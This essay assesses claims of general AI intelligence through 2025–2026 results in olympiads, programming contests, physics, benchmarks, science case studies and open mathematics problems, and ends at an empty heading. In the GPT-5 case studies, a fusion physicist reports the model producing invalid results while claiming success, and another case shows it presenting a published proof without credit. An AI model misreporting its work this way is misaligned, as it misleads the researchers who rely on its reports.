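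The start-up Harmonic combined the two approaches in Aristotle, the system it used to produce formal proofs of five problems in 2025. According to the Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025), a language model drafts a proof in ordinary language, splits it into small steps called lemmas and translates those into Lean. A search then tries to prove each lemma, and the model revises the plan around any that fail. In a draft for Problem 4, the model confused a sequence that always decreases with one that decreases at some point. Lean rejected this version, and Aristotle repaired the argument.

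Harmonic used a version of Aristotle fine-tuned for contest mathematics, and staff translated the problem statements into Lean by hand. Aristotle also retrained on its own failed attempts as it worked.

Axiom Math's AxiomProver needs less help. It takes a problem in ordinary language and does the translation itself, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Zhao's *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (2026) describes it as an ensemble of AI agents. Axiom reports in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) that an official supervisor gave the company the problems for each part of the 2025 Putnam exam as that part began, and that the system solved eight of the twelve within the exam time and the rest over the following days.

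These results are among the most trustworthy in the field because a computer checks the proofs, but a system that only proves theorems is as narrow as a calculator. The 2025 results from OpenAI and Google were stronger evidence of generality because they came from LLMs.

### Three lines and a triangle

Problem 1 of the 2025 Olympiad shows how differently a person and a machine can reach the same conclusion. The problem concerns all the points (a, b) whose coordinates are positive whole numbers with a + b no greater than n + 1. These points form a triangle with n points along each side. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. If n is at least 3 and n different lines cover all the points, how many of the lines can be sunny?

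The answer is 0, 1 or 3, whatever the size of the triangle. The key step is to show that when n is 4 or more, one of the lines must run along a side. The triangle's edge has 3n − 3 points, because each side has n and each of the three corners belongs to two sides. A line that does not run along a side meets the edge at most twice, so n such lines cover at most 2n edge points. When n is 4 or more, 2n is less than 3n − 3, so some edge points would be left uncovered.

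A line along a side of the triangle is not sunny. Removing it and its points leaves a triangle one size smaller, with one fewer line and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this leaves three lines and six points.

Only three sunny lines pass through two of these six points. They join (1,1) to (2,2), (1,2) to (3,1), and (1,3) to (2,1). Together they cover all six points, so three sunny lines are possible. One is also possible, using the line through (1,1) and (2,2) and the two sides that meet at (1,1). Zero is possible with three vertical lines.

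A solution cannot have exactly two sunny lines. If the third line runs along a side, it leaves three points, no two of which share a sunny line, so the two sunny lines miss at least one of them. If it does not run along a side, it covers at most two points. The sunny lines must then cover the other four, which form two of the three pairs that share a sunny line. The only line through the last pair is also sunny, so the third line cannot cover both points.

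Gemini 2.5 Pro's proof, which Huang and Yang print in full, reaches the key step by algebra. It supposes that no line runs along a side, so that each line passes through exactly one point on each side. Say the line through (1, j) meets the bottom side at (s, 1) and the sloping side at a point whose first coordinate is t. Then

t = n + 1 − j + (n − j)(j − 1)/(s − j)

Since t must be a whole number from 1 to n, the line for j = 2 has only one possible position. That leaves no possible position for the line for j = 3, which is a contradiction. The argument is correct, but it takes a page of cases to prove what counting the edge points proves in a few lines of text.

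OpenAI's and Google's proofs used similar algebra. Epoch AI suggested that this was because LLMs have nothing like human spatial intuition and needed extra thinking time to find a symbolic alternative. This explanation is plausible for those proofs, but other solutions to the same problem are evidence against it as a general rule.

Under Huang and Yang's procedure, Grok-4 and GPT-5 both gave the short argument comparing 3n − 3 with 2n. GPT-5 might have been exposed to a published solution because it came out after the contest, but Grok-4 came out before it. Aristotle's proof was algebraic because the system had to write in Lean. The Harmonic Team calls the geometric fact obvious but "cumbersome to formulate and justify formally in Lean".

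The example shows that a picture can make a problem easy for people, and that a system may solve the same problem without using the picture. The algebra doesn't show that LLMs have a fixed limit, and it doesn't make the proofs less valid. A finished proof is also a poor record of how a student or a machine found it.

### What the two laboratories said about preparation

OpenAI presented its 2025 result as a by-product of general progress. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, a news report from that July, quotes a company statement describing its system as "the same kind of LLM we train for language, coding, and science". In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes Noam Brown contrasting the system with earlier ones for games such as Go and poker, which researchers spent years developing to master one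 narrow domain.

According to the same news report, the team had not initially planned to enter the competition. Two of its members described a more deliberate effort in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). Alexander Wei said that a few months beforehand they saw a chance of doing really well at the IMO and "wanted to make a mad dash to get there". Sheryl Hsu found it inspiring "to push specifically for that". Brown also said that the work had involved collecting, curating and training on high-quality mathematical data.

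These statements are compatible if "general-purpose" describes the method, because a team can focus on applying a method to one subject even if it suits many. OpenAI also said that it had not trained the model specifically on IMO tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, but critics pointed out that it had disclosed neither the training data nor the costs. Without the data, outsiders can't tell how much olympiad-style mathematics the model was trained on.

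Google was more open about how it prepared its model for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Luong and Lockhart write that the company gave the model extra reinforcement learning with theorem-proving data, a curated collection of good solutions, and general hints on how to approach IMO problems.

The hints probably mattered least. Huang and Yang first had Gemini solve Problem 1 with a hint to use induction (proving a case from the one before it) and Problem 2 with a hint to use coordinates. When they removed only the hints, Gemini still solved both problems but used more computation. The experiment covered only two problems and one model, but it suggests that general advice saves computation more than it supplies ideas. It did not test the effect of Google's collection of solutions, which could have taught the model much more.

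The method should extend to fields where experts need time to judge work but end up agreeing. The Olympiad results are much weaker evidence that it would extend to work on which good judges differ. Brown called proofs hard to verify because they run to several pages and take experts hours to grade. But Wei said mathematics is a good proving ground because it is "fairly objective", whereas readers would disagree about a poem. DeepSeek's verifier also depended on mathematicians who could apply one marking scheme consistently.

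### New questions, familiar kinds of question

A model can do well in an exam because it has seen the answers, or because it has practised many similar questions. The systems that OpenAI and Google used at the IMO in July 2025 could not have seen the answers, because the problems were new. The IMO's selectors also try to reject any proposal that is too similar to a known problem, as Huang and Yang note. The AIME has no such requirement, and 8 of its 30 problems in 2025 closely resembled problems already online.

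The dates don't rule out leaked solutions for every result. DeepSeek published its paper four months after the 2025 Olympiad, when solutions were widely available online. GPT-5 was also released too late for a clean test. Huang and Yang reply that any leak would have raised GPT-5's score in MathArena's test as well, so the gain from their procedure is still real. This is a good defence of the procedure, but it doesn't show that GPT-5's score measures original problem-solving.

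The developers themselves describe how the systems practiced. A student who solved three problems a day would need 16 years to get through DeepSeek's 17,503, and no person could work through AlphaProof's 80 million. AlphaProof went further by also practicing on variants of the contest problems themselves. Students also try easier versions of a question when they are stuck, but they do it within the four and a half hours allowed.

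Human contestants practise heavily too. In the United States they advance through the American Mathematics Competitions, the AIME and the national olympiad, and each stage resembles the next more closely than it resembles ordinary schoolwork. They study past papers and standard techniques, and many use the website from which DeepSeek took its problems. People still regard their medals as legitimate, since even a contestant who has seen a thousand functional equations must work out how to solve the next one.

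Practice is therefore no reason to deny that the systems solved the problems. Chen and colleagues would add that the amount of practice doesn't matter, as with the chess master in their commentary. But how much the systems practised, and on what, does affect what else one can infer from their success. If a school drills its pupils for one exam, they still earn their marks, but the marks become a worse guide to how they would do in subjects the school neglected. Likewise, when a company has trained a system hard on olympiad problems, the system's Olympiad score is weaker evidence of ability beyond mathematics, and Chen and colleagues use such scores as evidence of that wider ability.

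### Do the public models of 2026 settle it?

In 2025, experimental models outperformed public ones, so special preparation was an obvious possible explanation for their results. A year later, public models had caught up. Systems from four companies got full marks in Deedy Das's informal test, and only one of those companies, Axiom Math, specialises in mathematics. The DeepSeek model that reached the gold cutoff for 12 cents was also public.

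The leading companies sell such models for all sorts of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published the same month as the 2026 Olympiad, lists gains in programming, computer use, long office tasks, and mathematical and scientific reasoning. Olympiad-level mathematics no longer requires a dedicated system, which removes the simplest form of the objection.

A public model may have had the same training as a special one, so its results could still owe something to practice. Hsu said in 2025 that the techniques behind the gold-level score were not in GPT-5, but that the team was excited to build them into future models. If OpenAI and its rivals did so, the public models of 2026 do well at olympiads partly because olympiad-style training is now a normal part of making them. A cleaner test would be to train a capable model without contest mathematics and then give it the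 Olympiad paper, but companies that want their models to be good at mathematics have little reason to do this.

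## Which hard problems outside the Olympiad have AI systems solved, and did one system solve them all?

The commentary's argument that AI has broad abilities depends on what AI systems have done outside mathematics. Besides the Olympiad, Chen and colleagues mention PhD exam problems, help for professional programmers, poetry, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed. They credit all of these to "LLMs" collectively, so the list could describe one very capable system or many narrower ones.

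### Programming contests

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams write programs to solve algorithmic problems, and a program gets no credit unless it is completely correct. At the 2025 World Finals, 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 problems, and four won gold.

The best human team solved 11 problems and OpenAI's system solved all 12. According to OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, whom Willison quotes, GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. Its first choice was right on 11 problems, and the hardest took nine submissions. GPT-5 answered 11 problems correctly, and only the experimental model solved the remaining one. Both models could run and test their code but had no internet access. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate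 programming contest* (2025) adds that an official judge evaluated the submissions alongside the students'.

*Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that Google's entry solved ten problems, which would have placed it second. One was Problem C, which no university team solved. The task is to fill several reservoirs with liquid as quickly as possible through a network of ducts. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many possible settings.

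Gemini's solution gave each reservoir a priority. Once the priorities are fixed, a standard technique called dynamic programming finds the best setting by building it up from smaller subproblems. To find the right priorities, Gemini used the minimax theorem. The slowest reservoir determines the total time, so the aim is to make its inflow as large as possible. If fᵢ is the inflow to reservoir i and wᵢ its priority, with the priorities adding up to 1, the theorem gives

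max over settings of (smallest fᵢ) = min over priorities of (max over settings of Σ wᵢfᵢ)

The right-hand side is easier to compute. The quantity to minimise is a bowl-shaped function of the priorities, with no local minimum other than the overall one, so a program can compare two points, discard the part of the range that cannot contain the minimum, and repeat. Gemini solved the problem within half an hour. The theorem and the search method are both well known, and the achievement was seeing that they applied to a problem about pipes.

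Lin and Cheng say that Google prepared its model for this kind of work with reinforcement learning on some of the hardest problems programmers have faced. They also say that several copies of the model proposed solutions, tested them and built on one another's attempts. The ICPC confirmed that the submitted programs were correct but, like the IMO, did not validate the system that produced them.

At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, OpenAI's system narrowly missed a bronze medal. A year later, an OpenAI system finished ahead of all but five of the 330 students. The company had trained a custom model for earlier contests but used a group of general-purpose models in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025).

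The hardest test was the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, which bring top competitive programmers to Japan. OpenAI sponsored the event and entered a system in an exhibition match. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. Two of the problems took it hours, though OpenAI's Borys Minaiev said it had usually finished in under an hour in tests on earlier contests. He also said that six months before the match it could not have solved most of these problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes the system as one model, comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small program around it to increase test-time compute.

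Programming contests extend the evidence to a second, neighbouring field. As with formal proofs, software can check the answers.

### Physics without the laboratory

The International Physics Olympiad (IPhO) is further from mathematics, at least for human contestants, who can earn 30 points for theory and 20 for experimental work. In 2025 the experimental tasks included building a balance to measure the Earth's magnetic field, and the top student scored 43.2 out of 50, according to Physics Today's *France hosts 55th International Physics Olympiad* (2025).

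The AI results cover only the theory exam. *Physics Supernova* describes an agent, a model that works through a task in steps, that scored 23.5 out of 30, which would have ranked 14th among the 406 contestants on that exam. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) reports that in early 2026 a simple agent using the public model Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got full marks in each of five runs. By then the problems had been public for more than half a year, so the solutions may have been in the model's training data.

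That doubt applies less to a result on the 2026 paper. Huawei announced that its assistant Xiaoyi scored 28.6 out of 30 on questions about relativistic scattering, optical reflections and magnetic refrigeration, according to *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Exceeds Gold Medal Line in Physics Olympiad Exam*. This is a company's account of its own product, but the score fits the trend. The systems have shown gold-level performance in theoretical physics. Chen and colleagues can reasonably say that a general intelligence needs no hands, but the theory paper also leaves out the intellectual work of designing an experiment and interpreting its results.

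### Questions chosen because models failed them

Unlike contests, which test one subject at a time, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) gives a single model 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. The other questions include one about how many paired tendons attach to a small bone near a hummingbird's tail and one that requires translating the Palmyrene script on a Roman tombstone.

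Contributors first tried each question on several leading models. A question went on to expert review only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse than chance. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which the reviewers then narrowed down.

GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly, o1 8.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.6% and GPT-5 25.3%. The models also had to state their confidence in each answer. Most were badly overconfident, with a typical gap of more than 70 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy. GPT-5's gap was smaller but still large, at 50 points.

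*Nature* published these figures shortly before the commentary. The 25% score is far below the 12 out of 12 at the ICPC, partly because the exam's questions were selected in a way that keeps scores low. A professor of classics would presumably also do badly on its questions about chemical reactions. The score still shows that in 2025 a leading public model had large gaps in specialist knowledge and often failed to recognise them.

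The published scores end with GPT-5, so they can't be used to judge the models of late 2026. The Consortium posts newer results online and notes that models have quickly gone from near zero to near perfect on other benchmarks. Newer scores warrant some caution because developers have had access to the public questions. The Consortium writes that even a very high score would not by itself indicate AGI, because the exam has no open-ended research or creative problems.

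### GPT-5 in the hands of working scientists

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to open-ended work. It collects cases in which researchers used the model on their own problems. Seven of the 14 authors list an affiliation with OpenAI, which makes GPT-5. The cases were also selected, so they can't show how often the model helps. They are still useful because the researchers describe what they typed, what went wrong and what they had to do themselves.

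The strongest case in physics comes from Robert Scherrer. Cosmic strings are hypothetical thin defects left over from the early universe, and loops of them would give off gravitational waves at a series of frequencies, numbered n = 1, 2, 3, .... Scherrer wanted a formula for the power at each frequency. After about six months, he had one that worked only for square loops and even n.

Scherrer gave the odd case to GPT-5 Pro, a version of the model that reasons for longer. It ran for several hours without answering, and he stopped it. When he tried again and mentioned his earlier paper, it took 40 minutes to produce a formula for large odd n that matched his formula for even n. It used a different method, which he had suspected might exist but had never found, and it supplied a correction for small n that he had not known about. Scherrer's numerical work had led him to expect the general form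 of the answer, but nobody had derived it. He had chosen the problem and reduced it to a single integral, and GPT-5 Pro did the part he had been unable to do.

Alexandru Lupsasca, one of the seven with an OpenAI affiliation, tested GPT-5 Pro on a result he already had. He asked for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole, and the model wrongly answered that there were none beyond trivial ones. He then asked the same question for empty, flat space. The model solved that, and then solved the black-hole version in 18 minutes without access to his paper. But Lupsasca knew there was something to find when he chose the flat-space question, and a researcher without the answer might have believed the first reply.

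The immunologist Derya Unutmaz gave GPT-5 Pro a figure from an experiment several years old. His laboratory had briefly exposed human T cells to a sugar-like drug and two weeks later found many more of an inflammatory type called Th17, but did not know why. GPT-5 Pro suggested that the drug disrupts the attachment of sugars to proteins on the cell surface, which weakens a signal that normally holds Th17 cells back. Unutmaz, a specialist in these cells, had not thought of this. The model also proposed reversing the effect by adding the sugar mannose, which the laboratory had already done successfully. Unutmaz concedes that the model's proposal may have come from a preprint. The model then correctly predicted the outcome of an unpublished experiment, in which the same drug made engineered immune cells better at killing cancer cells.

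That last prediction is impressive because GPT-5 Pro could not have looked up the result. But it only had to say whether killing would go up, go down or stay the same, and the person who judged the answers already knew the results.

Brian Spears, a fusion physicist, needed a simplified simulation of burning fuel. GPT-5 took minutes to write code that he thought would have taken him a few working days. It was much worse at finding conditions where the simulation showed anything interesting, and it produced empty or invalid results "while claiming that glory had been achieved". Spears spent hours adjusting the settings himself. He concluded that a user has to be "a very confident physicist" to know when to push back.

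A model's correct answer may already have been published, even if it seems new to the scientists who asked for it. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several false arguments, it gave an elegant proof of half the answer. They were delighted, but then learnt that Noga Alon had published exactly the same proof nearly three years earlier, which GPT-5 had not mentioned.

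### A drug prediction that the laboratory confirmed

A different kind of model produced the clearest example of a hypothesis that came before its experiment. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface for the immune system to inspect, a process called antigen presentation. Some tumours escape the immune system because they display too few fragments. Researchers at Google and Yale looked for a drug that would increase antigen presentation only where a little interferon, an immune signalling protein, was already present.

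They used C2S-Scale 27B, which they built from Google's language model Gemma-2. The model reads each cell as a "cell sentence", a list of gene names ordered from most to least active (Rizvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*). The team trained it on more than 50 million human and mouse cells and related scientific text, then tuned it for particular tasks, such as predicting how cells respond to a drug.

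*How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes a simulation of more than 4,000 drugs in two settings, one based on patient samples with low levels of interferon and the other on isolated cells with no immune surroundings. The team looked for drugs predicted to raise antigen presentation only in the first setting. Between 10% and 30% of the hits were already in the literature, but silmitasertib, which blocks the enzyme CK2, was not. Its predicted effect differed strikingly between the two settings.

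The laboratory test used a type of human cell that the model had not seen in training. The prediction was about the combination of silmitasertib and a low dose of interferon, so it was important to test each separately too. Silmitasertib alone had no effect, and the interferon alone had a modest one. Together they raised antigen presentation by roughly 50%. The increase depended on the dose, and *Google AI releases C2S-Scale 27B model* (2025) gives gains in one cell model of 13.6% at a low dose and 34.9% at a dose a hundred times higher.

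People chose the goal, designed the two-part search and ran the experiments. The model picked out a drug that nobody had linked to this effect. Azizi and Perozzi describe a test of only one prediction, so the result doesn't establish a success rate, and turning an effect in cultured cells into a treatment would take much more work. But C2S-Scale made its prediction before the experiment, which GPT-5 Pro did not do in Unutmaz's case.

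### One system or many?

A list of things that "LLMs" have done is evidence of general intelligence only if the same system has both the breadth and the depth. A university's professors can together translate Palmyrene, model a fusion target and win a programming contest, but probably none of them can do all three, and we would not conclude that the university has an unusually general mind.

| Feat | System | General-purpose? | Public at the time? |
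|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025, five of six problems | OpenAI's experimental model | Yes, by OpenAI's account | No |
| IMO 2025, five of six problems | Advanced Gemini Deep Think | Yes, with extra training for proofs | No |
| ICPC 2025, 12 of 12 | GPT-5 and an experimental model | Yes, by OpenAI's account | GPT-5 only |
| ICPC 2025, 10 of 12 | Advanced Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Yes, with extra training on hard coding problems | Only a lighter version |
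| Silmitasertib prediction, 2025 | C2S-Scale 27B | No, built for cell biology | Yes, released with the result |
| Science case studies, 2025 | GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro | Yes | Yes |
| HLE, 25.3% | GPT-5 | Yes | Yes |
| IPhO 2025 theory, full marks | Agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Yes | Yes |
| AtCoder 2026, five of five | Model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small harness | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Released the same week |

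The objection was partly right in early 2026. The best results in mathematics and programming came from systems that outsiders could not use or test on anything else. The drug prediction came from C2S-Scale, a model unsuited to the Olympiad. It can handle only 8,192 tokens at once, a small fraction of what DeepSeek's prover can write in one response. Rizvi and colleagues report that C2S-Scale surpasses general-purpose LLMs at analysing cells, which gives little reason to credit its discovery to LLMs in general.

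In one of the GPT-5 case studies, the best AI result again came from models the public did not have. Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first draft of a paper about an optimisation method that moves downhill in steps. The draft proved that each step gains no more than the one before, provided the step size is at most 1/L, where L limits how fast the slope can change. GPT-5 Pro extended this to 1.5/L. The human researchers had already reached the true limit, 1.75/L, in a later draft. OpenAI's internal models, which can think for hours, also reached 1.75/L, without seeing the paper.

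Some public models are also less capable than the best ones. Vals AI ranks 46 models on IOI problems, and the bottom four score below 22%.

But the objection asks too much if it requires one machine to hold every record. No human could do that, and a person with depth in mathematics, physics and programming would already count as unusually broad. It is fairer to ask how much one model could do, and by the end of 2025 GPT-5 had done a good deal. It wrote correct solutions to 11 of the 12 ICPC problems, and it solved five IMO problems with Huang and Yang's checking procedure. According to Neurohive's *P1*, it outscored P1, a model trained for physics, on the 2025 physics theory paper, where P1's 21.2 points were enough for gold. One version of GPT-5 also found Scherrer's formula.

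Each of these results needs a qualification. An unreleased model selected the ICPC submissions, the IMO solutions were online before GPT-5 came out, and the scientists mostly used GPT-5 Pro, which is given more time per question than the ordinary version. Still, the systems are variations on one general-purpose model, and they show depth in at least three subjects. The commentary would have been more convincing if it had made its case for a named model like this one.

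Whether a model and the software around it (its harness) count as one system is partly a matter of choice. A harness that lets a model draft, check and revise seems no more objectionable than giving a person paper and an extra hour, as long as the same harness works for any subject. A group of different models, with one choosing among the others' answers, is closer to a committee than to a single system. OpenAI's ICPC entry was a small group of this kind, while its AtCoder entry a year later was a single model with a harness.

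That change is typical of 2026. Public models got full marks on that year's IMO problems in Deedy Das's test, and a public Gemini model got full marks on physics theory. The model that won at AtCoder was comparable to one that OpenAI released the same week. General-purpose models have also begun to solve open problems in mathematics. By late 2026 it is no longer plausible that mathematics, physics and programming must each require a different system.

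The evidence that one system can solve hard problems across fields is weakest in biology. The confirmed drug prediction came from a specialised model, and Unutmaz's experience with GPT-5 Pro suggests that a general model could do similar work but doesn't show that one has. The rest of the evidence for single models comes from several companies' products, each with its own set-up and computing budget. An independent group could settle the question by giving one released model, with a fixed harness and computing budget, that year's mathematics, physics and programming contest papers and asking it to predict laboratory results that nobody yet knows.

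## Does success in contests extend to discovering new mathematics?

Olympiad contestants know that every problem has a solution that strong students can find within hours using fairly standard techniques, so they can, for example, drop an approach that seems to need fifty pages. The problem setters have also already found a worthwhile question and stated it exactly.

In research, unlike in a contest, the statement a mathematician is trying to prove may be false, or it may be true but beyond every known technique. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes ordinary research as grinding through examples, guessing at intermediate results, and using the wrong guesses to find the right definitions. Researchers also have to decide which questions are worth years of effort. One could therefore accept that AI systems won these contests and still doubt that they can discover new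 mathematics.

### The objection from the Erdős problems

When Chen and colleagues published their commentary, the main evidence of AI discoveries in mathematics came from the Erdős problems. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand questions, many of which can be stated in a sentence or two.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied to the commentary that the solutions to these problems change little. They cite Tao for the view that the solutions mainly reflect an ability to "rapidly search, recombine, and iterate over existing techniques". They add that a place on Erdős's list doesn't make a problem deep, since some stayed open only because few people had tried them. (Most of their reply concerns a different question, whether behaviour can establish intelligence at all.)

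The point about obscurity was fair at the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems raised the same doubts about whether the solved Erdős problems were significant and how hard people had tried to solve them. Success rates were also low. One AI agent resolved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems its developers gave it, about what one would expect if it could solve only the neglected, easier ones.

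The objection that AI systems only recombine known techniques is harder to test. Nearly all mathematics combines known techniques, so a critic can describe almost any proof that way once it exists. Applied strictly, the objection would disqualify most human research too. It is more useful as a prediction that, if AI systems can only search quickly through existing methods, they will do well on neglected problems and keep failing on famous ones, where experts have spent decades trying the obvious combinations.

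### Research questions with known answers

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set a trial called First Proof, which came closer to research than any contest. They posed ten questions from their own work and had not yet published the answers, so no model could have read the proofs. One team had several AI models write proofs, mark one another's work and check parts of it formally. The team attempted seven of the questions and got three right and one partly right. This was a modest result, but the questions came from research rather than an exam.

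FrontierMath is a larger test of the same kind, with four tiers of very hard problems whose answers Epoch AI already knows. Scores on the hardest tier rose quickly, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points*. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about 75% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded all four tiers, but that can hardly explain why a competitor's model scored highest.

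FrontierMath leaves out part of what makes research hard, because the solver knows that an answer exists. Epoch AI has since built two benchmarks without that assurance. One uses problems that nobody has solved, but a program can check any proposed solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the other, a set of 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected them for their significance, and an AI system must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget.

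A fixed list also exposes failures, which company announcements tend to leave out. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said each solution had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

By then the Erdős problems had become better evidence. In May an OpenAI model resolved the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cites this result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. GPT-5.4 Pro solved another Erdős problem, about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, said the solution was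 from "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary volume containing the most elegant proof of every theorem. That praise suggests the solution was more than a mechanical search through standard methods.

### A famous problem and a human method

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. If u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force, they are

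∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

The viscosity term smooths the flow, while the term (u·∇)u, which describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, can concentrate it. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that blowup can happen in the version of the problem that allows a smooth outside force. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

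People had already found a promising route, which Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, traces to work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) explained on the social network Mastodon that their method starts with a flow and adds a small, localised ripple on a much finer scale. The larger flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple barely affects the flow. At the right moment before the blowup, the ripple takes over, and the next, still finer ripple grows in the same way. The difficulty was doing this without a rough outside force.

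Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University overcame that difficulty, with substantial help from AI, for several related equations, including the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Buckmaster posted the results hours before OpenAI's announcement, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that the two men alleged OpenAI had exploited leaked details of their research. OpenAI denies having seen their work. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) uses the dispute to ask what counts as an AI discovery.

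If OpenAI's agents followed the same method, as Buckmaster maintains, the Navier–Stokes result partly supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues. In that case, people supplied the central strategy and AI carried it further than anyone had. But the problem is well known, and completing a known strategy is often the hardest part of a proof.

In November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup with no outside force, again with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, recognised the strategy as one experts had expected to work. A computer first builds an approximate solution that repeats its pattern on ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it.

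### Old tricks in unexpected places

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to its model. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234, or just under 6% of the problems posed. The model settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14.

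Mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, so a 6% success rate is not comparable to a 6% score in an exam, which would be poor. Most human attempts at such problems also fail, and nobody records the failures.

One of the results is on the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and extends to complex numbers s for which the sum itself makes no sense. The zeros of this function control how irregularly the primes are spaced. Leaving aside some well-understood ones, they all have a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis states that the real part is always exactly 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from thin slivers at the edges of this strip. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and by symmetry none has one below 1/8.

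This limits how far the number of primes below x can differ from the predicted number. The new bound on the error is roughly x to the power 7/8, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would give roughly the square root of x. For example, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰. The October result limits the error in the predicted number to about 10⁷⁰, and the full hypothesis would limit it to about 10⁴⁰.

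Leech and colleagues describe the proof as containing a new sieve (a tool for counting numbers by filtering out those with unwanted factors), but the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. That is recombination by almost any definition. Yet no specialist in the field had found the combination, though it was available to all of them. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called the result one that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", meaning the full Riemann hypothesis.

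Roman Sauer makes the same point in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses that mathematicians sent to the site Proofs and Prompts in the days after the release. Sauer recalled the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they reuse again and again. One of Sauer's own is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics about the long-run behaviour of changing systems. Two of OpenAI's solutions used this trick, on problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". Sauer nonetheless called the solutions "deeply creative".

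Sauer's reaction shows why "recombination" is a weak criticism, even though it correctly describes where the ideas came from. Seeing that a tool from one area would settle a question in another is much of what mathematicians admire in each other. It is also some evidence of flexibility, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues consider essential to general intelligence.

OpenAI's next major result was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension, on 18 October 2026. A Lean version followed the next day. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge made in 1991, says that waves can focus very sharply only for short periods, so at a typical moment they are far less focused than at their peak. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a set can be if it contains a line segment pointing in every direction. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions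 in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved Kakeya in three dimensions in 2025. The key step in OpenAI's proof was a newly constructed auxiliary equation, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026).

### The Riemann hypothesis

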